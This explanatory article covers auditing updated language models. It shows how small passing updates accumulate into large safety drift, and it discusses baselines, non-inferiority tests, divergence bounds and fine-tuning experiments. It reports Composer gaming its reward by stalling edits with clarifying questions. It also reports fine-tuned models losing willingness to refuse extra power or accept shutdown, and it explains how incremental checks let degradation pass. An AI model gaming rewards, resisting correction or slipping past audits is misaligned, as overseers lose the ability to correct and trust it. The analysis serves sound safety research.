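# Cumulative drift and the choice of baseline for auditing updated AI models

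## What an audit baseline is and why updated models need one

An audit baseline is the version of an AI model that evaluators compare a newer version against to decide whether the newer one is safe enough to use. Evaluators need a baseline because developers keep changing their models after a thorough examination and rarely repeat the whole examination for each change. The choice of baseline matters because comparing a model with last week's version and comparing it with the version that passed the examination a year ago can lead to opposite verdicts.

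### How a model changes after release

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called *weights*, to predict what text should come next. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output is from what the engineers wanted, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the model can do and which requests it will refuse depend on the resulting weights.

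The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model again. Any such change to a deployed model is an *update*. The most familiar kind is *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's customer-service transcripts. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models it tested ranged from coding helpers to models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

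Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights towards behaviour that received higher rewards. They can continue this training after release, and some now base the rewards on interactions with live users, so that the model learns during deployment.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system of this kind at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its coding model Composer, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the updated model through its test suites and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor says it can ship a new version that often, which would come to more than thirty versions a week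 without a pause.

The same post describes a model drifting in an unwanted direction. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of sessions with edits would have dropped steeply.

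An update can also make a model less safe when its training data contains nothing harmful. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, reviews experiments in which researchers trained a model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, and it then complied with harmful requests more often. Other groups have replicated this across several families of open models. The proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a fairly narrow part of the weights, which training for an unrelated task can overwrite. Researchers disagree about how cleanly that part could be isolated, since some find that changes to safety and changes to capability do not separate neatly.

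### What an audit examines, and why it covers one version

A *full audit* here means a complete examination of a model's safety-relevant properties against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should examine whole companies, including their security practices and decision-making. Updates most directly affect the part of such an audit that covers the model itself.

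Much of that part consists of observing what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published alongside the model, is mostly the developer's own work rather than an independent audit, but it gives a fair idea of the range of tests. Testers sent the model harmful requests, both singly and over long conversations, and recorded how often it complied. They also gave it control of a computer and tried to get it to carry out malicious tasks. Experts in biological and chemical defence planned attacks with its help, then rated how useful that help had been on a scale from 0 to 4.

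An auditor with enough access can also examine a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works through a text. Interpretability tools can partly translate these into recognisable concepts. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with such tools went through transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked this to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, against 32% for Claude Opus 5 a few months earlier. A model can recognise a test without writing so, and its good conduct in the test may then not carry over to real use, so auditors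 have a strong reason to examine activations as well as answers.

All this evidence comes from running particular weights, and strictly it holds only for those weights. The *certified model* is the exact version that passed the full audit. Brundage and colleagues want a certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model, and they warn that an audit's conclusions may mislead "within days or weeks". The configuration should be included because behaviour can change without an update. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats switching between a model's "thinking" and direct-answer modes, with identical weights, as a possible source of changed safety.

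If engineers could calculate how a change in the weights would change a model's behaviour, one audit might cover a whole family of versions. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues work towards this in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). They compute a region around the existing weights in which every setting provably meets a stated limit, then force each update to stay inside it. They tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages, which is still far from certifying that a leading chatbot is honest. Without such a guarantee, they write, each update to a safety-critical model needs a complete re-evaluation, which is often impractical because of the computation required, delay or missing data.

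Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest of their four levels of audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months, though these estimates are very uncertain. Nobody will repeat that every five hours. Even companies with much slower release schedules rely on earlier assessments. Anthropic periodically publishes a comprehensive risk report and explains how each new model changes the latest report's conclusions. For models that do not push the frontier, it may leave out the most laborious tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the company's earlier judgment that an older model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). It adds that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties".

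### Baselines, margins and floors

To check an updated model, an evaluator compares its score on some property, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses, with that of an earlier version, the *baseline*. An *incremental baseline* is the version just before the update, so it moves forward with every release. Cursor's check is of this type, since its stated worry is that an updated version may be "worse than the previous one in unexpected ways". A *fixed reference* is a single version, usually the certified model, with which the evaluator compares every later update. *Cumulative drift* is the total change in the property between the certified model and the current one.

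Scores fluctuate, and some loss may be acceptable in exchange for a better product, so evaluators allow a *margin*, the largest loss on the property that the check lets through. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on problems it generates, includes an explicit margin in its release rule. A new version must beat the current one on fresh tasks, and its accuracy on the test suite of every earlier release may not drop by more than 0.05, or five percentage points. The rule treats any check that was not run as failed.

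Test scores are only estimates from a sample of questions, so the evaluator also has to settle what to do when the data are unclear. A *non-inferiority test* passes a new version only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. The starting assumption, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, is that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the evaluator gives that up only when the evidence contradicts it. In symbols, let D be the new version's measured score minus the baseline's, ε the margin and σ the standard error of D (roughly, how far the measurement tends to miss). At the usual 5% error level the version passes if

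D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

A more lenient rule would pass any version unless the data show a loss beyond the margin, that is, whenever D + 1.645σ ≥ −ε. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how differently this rule behaves from a non-inferiority test. Suppose the true loss is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The lenient rule passes this bad update about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test. Noisier measurements make the lenient rule easier to pass, so a developer who tests carelessly gets more approvals. In a simulation with 32 categories of questions, one of which exceeded the margin by 0.002, the lenient rule passed the update in 99.7% of trials and a non-inferiority test passed it in 2.6%. Because the excess was so small, the simulation is better evidence about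 error rates than about serious harm. A strict test can also reject updates for lack of data. On real digit-recognition data, the paper's procedure went back to the old model every time because there were too few test examples to show that the new model was within the margin.

The formula works for any baseline. A faultless non-inferiority test against the previous version is still a test against the previous version.

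An *absolute floor* is a minimum score that every version must reach, whatever earlier versions scored, so it needs no baseline. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use one to define a safe update, requiring the expected value of some measure of badness to stay at or below a fixed limit, whatever data the developer trains on. If the measure is the error rate and the limit is 0.1, every version must be right at least 90% of the time. The model must therefore meet the limit before anyone updates it.

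### Intended change and drift

For an auditor, drift is change in a property that the audit certified. Change alone doesn't indicate a problem, because developers update models to change them. For example, 3.13% fewer users sent dissatisfied follow-ups after Cursor updated Composer, which was an intended improvement.

One update can bring both improvements and regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, but a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. In longer conversations, the model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Averaging these results would hide most of what an auditor needs to know.

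An average score can also hide losses within a single test. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85, but the new one gets 6 of the original 80 wrong. The score rises five points even though the new version fails 7.5% of the questions the old one got right. If the questions are harmful requests and a correct answer is a refusal, the new version looks safer overall but complies with six requests that the old one refused.

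A change can count as drift even if the developer wants it, because some audit findings depend on what a model is unable to do. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. Any developer would want the next model to have better scientific judgement, but that improvement would weaken the finding. Anthropic therefore rechecked these weaknesses in Opus 5.5 and reported that the new model had not improved on several of them.

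### Two questions and three versions

An evaluator can ask whether a new version of a model is worse than the last one, or whether the original audit still holds. These questions can have different answers after only two updates. Suppose that version A passes a full audit, that the margin is two percentage points, and, for simplicity, that the evaluators measure every score exactly.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Loss against previous version | Loss against version A | Coding tasks solved |
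|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (certified) | 98% | – | – | 60% |
| B | 96.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 66% |
| C | 95% | 1.5 points | 3 points | 71% |

B passes against A and C passes against B, but C fails against A. Out of every thousand harmful requests, A complied with 20 and C complies with 50, and the rule would allow the next update to lower the refusal rate by another 1.5 points. An absolute floor of 96% on the refusal rate would have stopped C, but a floor of 90% would not have.

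The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If B had refused 99.5% of harmful requests and C 97%, C would fail against B by half a point. But it would be only one point below the model that the auditors approved, so the audit's finding on refusals would still hold.

Even a comparison with A can't fully show whether the audit still holds, because it covers only what the evaluators measure again. C solves many more coding tasks than A. If the auditors had cleared A partly because it couldn't program well enough to break into computer systems, that conclusion might no longer hold, even if no safety score had fallen.

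Published assessments already show that a result can depend on the standard of comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low in absolute terms but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. The company's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 and less than in Mythos 5. The same measurements would therefore count as a regression if the baseline were Opus 5 and an improvement if it were Mythos 5.

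## How small passing changes add up to a large one

In the example of versions A, B and C, two updates each passed with a loss of 1.5 points, and together they left the model 3 points below the version that auditors had certified. Over a longer chain of updates, the margin and the number of updates determine the maximum drift, but the actual drift depends mostly on whether the changes keep going in the same direction.

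### What a limit on each step guarantees

Let s₀ be the certified model's score on some property, s₁ the score after the first update, and so on up to sₙ. A check with an incremental baseline and a margin ε requires, at every update i, that

sᵢ ≥ sᵢ₋₁ − ε.

The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, because the scores in between cancel out:

s₀ − sₙ = (s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ) ≤ nε.

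The rule guarantees only that version n is within n times the margin of the certified model, because a chain that loses exactly the margin ε at every update passes every check. With a margin of two points, twelve updates may lower the score by 24 points, and fifty may lower it by 100, the entire scale. The limit also depends on how the developer packages the changes, since splitting one large update into ten small ones multiplies the permitted loss by ten.

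Medical statisticians know this problem from drug and treatment trials. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that if treatment C is non-inferior to B and B is non-inferior to A, C is not necessarily non-inferior to A, because the gap between C and A may exceed the margin. Researchers use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline that follows when each product is shown to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

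Requiring each update to improve something doesn't prevent cumulative drift. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to diagnostic software, measuring its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The approval rule required each update to improve one measure and stay within 5 points on the other. Every proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so each update met the rule. But every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twelve updates would lower each by 7.5. Under the policy that compared each model with the last approved one, both measures ended significantly below where they started.

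### Limits on everything a model might write

A model can keep the same refusal rate while changing which requests it refuses. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a statistic that would reveal this. It is the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

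where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. These shares add up much as losses do. If the first and last versions treat a request differently, its outcome must have changed at some update in between, so the share that differs from end to end is at most the sum of the shares at each update. Twelve updates that each change 1% of outcomes can change up to 12%, or less if later updates undo earlier changes. The statistic does not register a change in what an answer says if the model still answers.

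To cover the content as well, one can compare whole probability distributions. For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. If P and Q are the distributions of two versions, their *total variation distance* is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

with the sum over all responses y. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no response. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of responses. This makes it a strong guarantee, as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out: a limit on total variation also limits the change in any evaluation metric. If the distance is 0.01 on some prompt, then the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt differs by at most one percentage point, however one defines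 "harmful".

Total variation obeys the *triangle inequality*, which means that going through an intermediate version can't be shorter than going direct. For any single response, |P − R| is at most |P − Q| + |Q − R|, and adding this up over all responses gives

TV(P₀, Pₙ) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) + TV(P₁, P₂) + … + TV(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ).

A limit of 0.01 on the total variation distance per update therefore allows a distance of at most 0.12 after twelve updates, the same n-times-margin bound as before. But harmless changes count in full. Two versions that refuse the same request in different words can be far apart in total variation, so a developer would struggle to keep the distance small.

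Developers more often use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

which is the average, over responses drawn from P, of how much more likely P makes them than Q does, on a logarithmic scale. Its popularity is largely due to convenience. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences for each token, and total variation has no such shortcut. But it can be infinite. Price and colleagues give the example of a system that samples from the 20 likeliest next tokens where another samples from the 30 likeliest. It also violates the triangle inequality, as *VIA-SD* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, notes in comparing the two measures.

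Versions A, B and C from the earlier example show the difference. They refuse 98%, 96.5% and 95% of harmful requests. If the only two outcomes are "refuse" and "comply", the distances are:

| Comparison | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| B to C | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| A to C directly | 0.030 | 0.012 |

In total variation the steps add up exactly, but the direct Kullback-Leibler divergence is nearly twice the sum of its steps, so an evaluator who adds up the divergences of successive updates will underestimate the total. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for bell-curve distributions, two small steps with divergences a and b can total up to about a + b + 2√(ab), so two equal steps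 can produce four times the divergence of one. This happens because the divergence between two bell curves of equal width grows with the square of the distance between their centres. Twelve equal shifts in one direction therefore give 144 times the divergence of one.

An evaluator who has only KL divergences can still bound the total change by using Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), to convert each divergence to a bound on total variation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses the inequality for a similar purpose. For example, an update with a KL divergence of 0.0002 has a total variation of at most 0.01, and these bounds can be added across updates.

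### Three patterns of accumulation

The bounds describe the worst case, but the usual result depends on how the steps relate to one another. Suppose each update changes a refusal rate by about s = 0.4 points.

If every update lowers the rate, the losses add up to ns. This could happen if users complain about unnecessary refusals and the developer makes each release refuse a little less.

If the changes are independent and as likely to raise the rate as to lower it, they partly cancel. The variances of independent changes add, so if each change has standard deviation s, the variance after n updates is ns² and the typical distance from the start is s√n.

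The steps may also be pulled back towards a target. Let xₙ be the distance from the target after n updates, and suppose that each round of training removes a fraction k of that distance before adding a random change:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₙ + random step.

Once the process has settled, the variance V stays the same from one update to the next, so V = (1 − k)²V + s². Solving for V gives V = s²/(2k − k²). The table uses k = 0.3.

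| Pattern | Typical cumulative drift | After 12 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one direction | ns | 4.8 points | 40 points |
| Independent random steps | s√n | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| Steps pulled back towards a target | s/√(2k − k²) | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Real updates probably mix the first two patterns, and the steady part eventually outgrows the random part. Suppose a model loses 0.1 points per update on average, but each update also brings a random change of 0.4 points, which hides the loss in any single update. After 16 updates the steady loss equals the typical random drift, and after 100 it is 10 points against 4. A developer that ships every five hours, as Cursor says it can, would reach 100 updates in about three weeks.

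The third, more hopeful pattern occurs when developers retrain each version towards the same written standard, such as a specification of which requests the model should refuse. This limits the total loss even if every update lowers the score. If each update lowers it by 0.4 points but also removes 30% of the gap left by earlier updates, the loss levels off at 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3 points.

Training can pull a model back from drift only if the target stays fixed. If developers train each version to imitate the one before it, or rewrite the standard along the way, the target moves with the model and nothing pulls it back. Even with a fixed standard, training corrects only the properties that the standard covers and the training can detect, so a model might stay close to its specification on refusals while some other tendency drifts. Only measurements on real chains of updates can settle which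 pattern a given property follows.

### Twelve updates that all pass

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each update lowers its true refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points. For each version, evaluators draw 10,000 new test prompts and run a non-inferiority test with a margin of two percentage points.

At the first update, the standard error of the measured difference is

σ = √((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.976 × 0.024)/10,000) ≈ 0.0021,

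or 0.21 points. The new version passes if its measured loss plus 1.645σ is no more than two points, so it can have a measured loss of up to 1.66 points. Its true loss is 0.4, and to fail it the measurement would have to miss by about six standard errors. The later comparisons are a little noisier, because a percentage is harder to pin down as it moves away from 100%, but the twelfth update still passes with a probability of 99.8%. The chance that all twelve pass is above 99%.

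| Updates so far | True refusal rate | Chance of passing against the previous version | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 96.8% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 96.4% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 5 | 96.0% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 6 | 95.6% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 93.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

After twelve updates, the model complies with 6.8% of harmful requests instead of 2%. The evaluators made no statistical mistake, because every update really was within two points of its predecessor. If they had used the same test to compare each update with the original model, the updates would have started to fail at the fourth or fifth. At the fifth, the true loss is exactly two points, and the test is designed to pass a loss of that size only 5% of the time.

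The rule would have allowed a loss of 24 points, down to a refusal rate of 74%, which is five times the loss in the example.

### Why "no significant regression" is a weaker check

Many evaluators ask only whether the new version is significantly worse than the old one. This is the lenient rule that Zhang and colleagues compared with a non-inferiority test, with the margin set to zero. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify uses both when it decides whether to release a change. If δ is the true change in a metric, the two tests start from opposite assumptions:

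| Test | Starting assumption | What the data must show to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −ε (unacceptably worse) | δ > −ε |
| Deterioration | δ ≥ 0 (no worse) | δ < 0 |

A release is therefore more likely to pass the deterioration test when there is little data. Axelsson explains that such a pass proves little, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small to detect a real one.

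Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions and then gave it 35 harmful requests. The model refused 79% of them, down from 87% before the training. That drop of more than 8 points was within the noise, since a test of that size reliably detects only drops of 11 to 23 points. The update would therefore have passed a check for "no significant regression" but failed a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin.

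Medical researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test for a difference was non-significant. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* found seven studies that claimed non-inferiority on the same grounds.

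With a lot of data, the deterioration test can be the stricter of the two. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* notes that in a very large trial, a treatment can be definitely worse and still count as non-inferior if the loss is smaller than the margin. The refusal example is such a case. With 10,000 prompts, a deterioration test would flag the first 0.4-point loss about 61% of the time, and would very probably flag at least one of the twelve. This is a reason to run both tests, as Spotify does. However, over twelve updates that change nothing, a deterioration test at the 5% level raises at least one false alarm about 46% of the time.

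### What happens when developers choose what passes

A developer can train several candidate updates and release the best of those that pass the check. When the quality the developer wants conflicts with the one the check protects, this selection turns random steps into steps in one direction.

Suppose that a developer trains five candidates for each update and releases the best coder. The candidates' refusal rates differ from the current version's randomly in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and have a correlation of −0.5 with coding skill. The best coder out of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in coding skill, so its refusal rate is on average 0.5 × 1.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.23 points lower. Over twelve updates this adds up to about 2.8 points, though hardly any candidate comes near the two-point margin in a single update. This happens without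 anyone wanting a less safe model, because the check accepts a one-point loss as readily as a one-point gain, and the developer has a reason to prefer candidates with the loss.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a candidate passes by error. A candidate whose loss is just over the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits ten of them, each tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The chance is higher if the developer can see the results and adjust the next candidate. Feng and colleagues give this ability to adjust as a reason why bio-creep is a particular risk for software.

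Selection also shifts losses into properties that the check leaves out, since nothing penalises them there. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of a model's behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. The clearest losses were in whether the model turned down extra power or resources for itself and whether it accepted being stopped or modified by its operator. The overall score did not change, so a developer who selected updates by that score would have had no reason to reject this one.

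### Why a property can also fall suddenly

Safety losses don't always come in even steps. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why safety can collapse quickly during fine-tuning on harmless data. They start from the idea, mentioned earlier, that safety depends on a narrow part of the weights, which they describe as a few directions in which small movements do a lot of damage. Training for an unrelated task at first moves the weights almost at right angles to these directions. But the training path is curved, and under certain conditions it bends towards them. The displacement along them then grows with the square of training time, and the damage with the square of the displacement, so the damage grows with at least the fourth power of training time.

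If the damage follows that curve exactly, doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16. An update that reduced safety by 0.1 units would reduce it by 1.6 if the developer trained twice as long, so passing a safety test after a short update would be poor evidence that a longer one is safe. The law covers only the early part of training, and the proof assumes for simplicity that the starting model is already optimal on each safety skill. The experiments tested other parts of the theory, on two small models. When the researchers retrained all the weights, a score for how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions mostly separated dangerous from harmless training data. The score did not separate them when the researchers used a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead.

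A fall can also look sudden because the test could not detect earlier changes. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and measured how often each copy declined to expand its own power or resources. The model can reason step by step before it answers, but an operator can switch this off to save time and money.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
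|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 90% | −9 points | −36 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

With reasoning on, the copies showed no detectable change until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse from 25% onwards, and readings of their internal activations also changed steadily. These were separate copies of a small model that Kaplan had deliberately harmed, not successive versions of one model, so they show only that tests with reasoning on can miss a loss as it builds up. If a chain of updates behaved this way, a check with reasoning on would pass every version up to 75% and catch the drop at 90%. The developer would then go back to the previous version, which scores well with reasoning on but is already 30 points worse with it off.

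## How far language models have drifted over chains of updates

Only a few groups have trained a model several times in a row and measured it after each round. In the most detailed of these experiments, safety fell at every round, even with a method designed to prevent it. Scores also change a lot between the versions that companies release, but they rise about as often as they fall.

### Five rounds of fine-tuning

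Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open 2023 chat model with about seven billion weights, on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. Each round used 5,000 ordinary examples, such as medical exam questions. After each round they computed a safety score out of 100. The score averages the percentage of 200 harmful requests that the model refused, its score on a truthfulness test, and 100 minus its score on a social bias test. They ran the chain five times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

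SafeAnchor compared ordinary fine-tuning with a protective method of the same name. The method first looks for the directions in the weights along which small changes most affect safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of that sensitivity. The method then removes most of each training adjustment's component along those directions, so that the model learns the new subject by changing its weights in other directions.

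| After training on | Ordinary score | Protected score | Protected: loss against previous version | Protected: loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 | 2.2% | 10.7% |

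Ordinary fine-tuning would fail almost any check immediately, since the first round lowered the score by 14%. Drift in the protected chain is harder to detect. Suppose a check allows a loss of up to 5% of the baseline's score, the tolerance Guo and colleagues use in their monitor. All five protected updates pass when compared with the previous version, but the programming update and the two after it fail when compared with the original. Five updates that each lost the full 5% would have left a score of 91.4 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 70.7, so the actual chain lost a little under half of what a check against the previous version allows.

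Noise also makes a single round hard to judge. The protected scores varied by about one point between runs, and each round lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7 points. A developer with only one run might reasonably attribute such a loss to chance, but not the total loss of 9.8 points.

A wider margin allows much more cumulative drift. Guo and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training data, at 10% of each subject's set. The score then fell by 8.9, 8.7, 9.0, 7.6 and 6.3 points over five successive updates. Each update would pass an audit that allowed a ten-point drop from the previous model, but together they lowered the score from 91.4 to 50.9.

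The order of the subjects made little difference. Across all six possible orders of training on medicine, law and programming, the final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and between 83.9 and 85.2 with the protected method. The score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a second open model, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 after three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning and to 82.6 with the protected method.

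Still, the results all come from one group and cover two models of seven billion weights, far smaller than leading chatbots. Only one of the models went through five rounds. The starting average of 91.4 is also surprisingly high for a model of that size, since it requires at least 74 on truthfulness even with perfect scores on refusals and bias. The shape of the decline is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

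### Why the protected model kept losing ground

The protective method itself uses a moving baseline, which may partly explain this. In each round, a penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to safety-related prompts, with change measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the version *before that round*. The baseline for the legal round therefore already included whatever the model had lost in the medical round.

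The method does include one comparison with the original. After each round, Guo and colleagues tested the model on 200 harmful prompts held out of training. If it refused less than 95% as often as the original had, they briefly retrained it on safe examples. The model fell below this threshold in three of 15 checks (three rounds in each of five runs). Retraining it once was enough each time, and raised the refusal score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average.

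The monitor covered only refusals, so it could not detect losses in truthfulness or increases in bias. Guo and colleagues give its threshold as 86.83, which is 95% of the original model's *composite* score. By the third round, the average composite score had fallen to 85.2. A monitor that used the composite would therefore have triggered repair in a typical run, whereas the refusal monitor did so after that round in only two of five runs.

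A repair rule like this pulls the model back towards a target, but only after the model has lost 5%. It can therefore keep refusals near the threshold but not near their original level. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% raised the final score after three rounds by only 0.6 points.

A defence that keeps training away from sensitive directions also has to recalculate them as the model changes. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that such a defence works only briefly without recalculation, because the directions shift during training. When Guo and colleagues switched off the recalculation their method does after each round, the score after three rounds fell from 85.2 to 80.1.

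They also measured how far the directions turned, on a scale where 0 means no change and two random sets of directions score almost 1. The three rounds turned them by 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29, which sum to 0.80, but the distance from start to finish was only 0.38. Some of the turning evidently cancelled out while the safety score kept falling. Internal measurements that seem to stabilise are therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stabilised.

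### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

In Guo and colleagues' chains, all ten changes, five ordinary and five protected, were losses, which fits the pattern of steps in one direction. If each protected round had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, five losses in a row would happen about 3% of the time.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a possible reason why drift might have a consistent direction. A model first learns from an enormous body of general text, and safety training then adds comparatively little data. According to the theory they build on, further training of almost any kind tends to move the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

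Bach and colleagues looked for the training examples that cause the most drift by ranking them by the size of their *gradient*, the adjustment to the weights that training on an example would produce. In a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, with an average answer of 11.5 tokens, which conflict with the model's tendency to write long replies. Training on these examples moved Qwen2.5-7B closer to its pre-safety version and further from its safety-trained one than training on examples with medium-sized gradients did.

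They then fine-tuned three models, with four to eight billion weights each, on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of 520 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. Averaged over the four rounds, the rate was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. When they trained only on medium-gradient examples, it was 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had started at 2.1% and 3.2%, so even with the filtered training, their average rates were several times as high as before fine-tuning.

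One alternative Bach and colleagues tried was to penalize divergence from the original safety-trained model, which served as a fixed reference. This barely helped, with rates of 33.5% and 43.6% for the first two models and a slightly worse rate than ordinary training for the third. Penalizing divergence from the original during training evidently does not replace the need to test the result against the original afterwards.

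These results look less regular than Guo and colleagues'. The attack success rates varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary training, and they depended heavily on the order of the tasks. With the penalty against the original, the same model averaged 43.6% in the main order and 11.0% when the medical questions came before the mathematics. The two experiments differ in models, data and safety measures, so it's hard to know which is more typical. But the total drift of a chain may depend on the order of its updates as well as their number and size.

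The averages don't show whether safety declined gradually or abruptly. Earlier work by Peng and colleagues, which Bach and colleagues summarise, suggests that the decline can be abrupt. Peng and colleagues changed the weights of popular open models by random amounts and tested the results. Small changes barely affected safety, but beyond a certain distance from the original weights it collapsed. They call the safe region a *safety basin*. General ability instead declined gradually with distance.

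If this picture is right, a model can move towards the edge of its basin while its test scores hardly change. Bach and colleagues measured the basin's size by averaging the safety of many randomly altered copies of a model. After one round of fine-tuning on medium-gradient examples, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.8%, a rise that a five-point margin would allow. Its basin score fell 17%, from 78.5 to 65.5. The next update would start closer to the edge, and testing refusals alone would barely reveal this.

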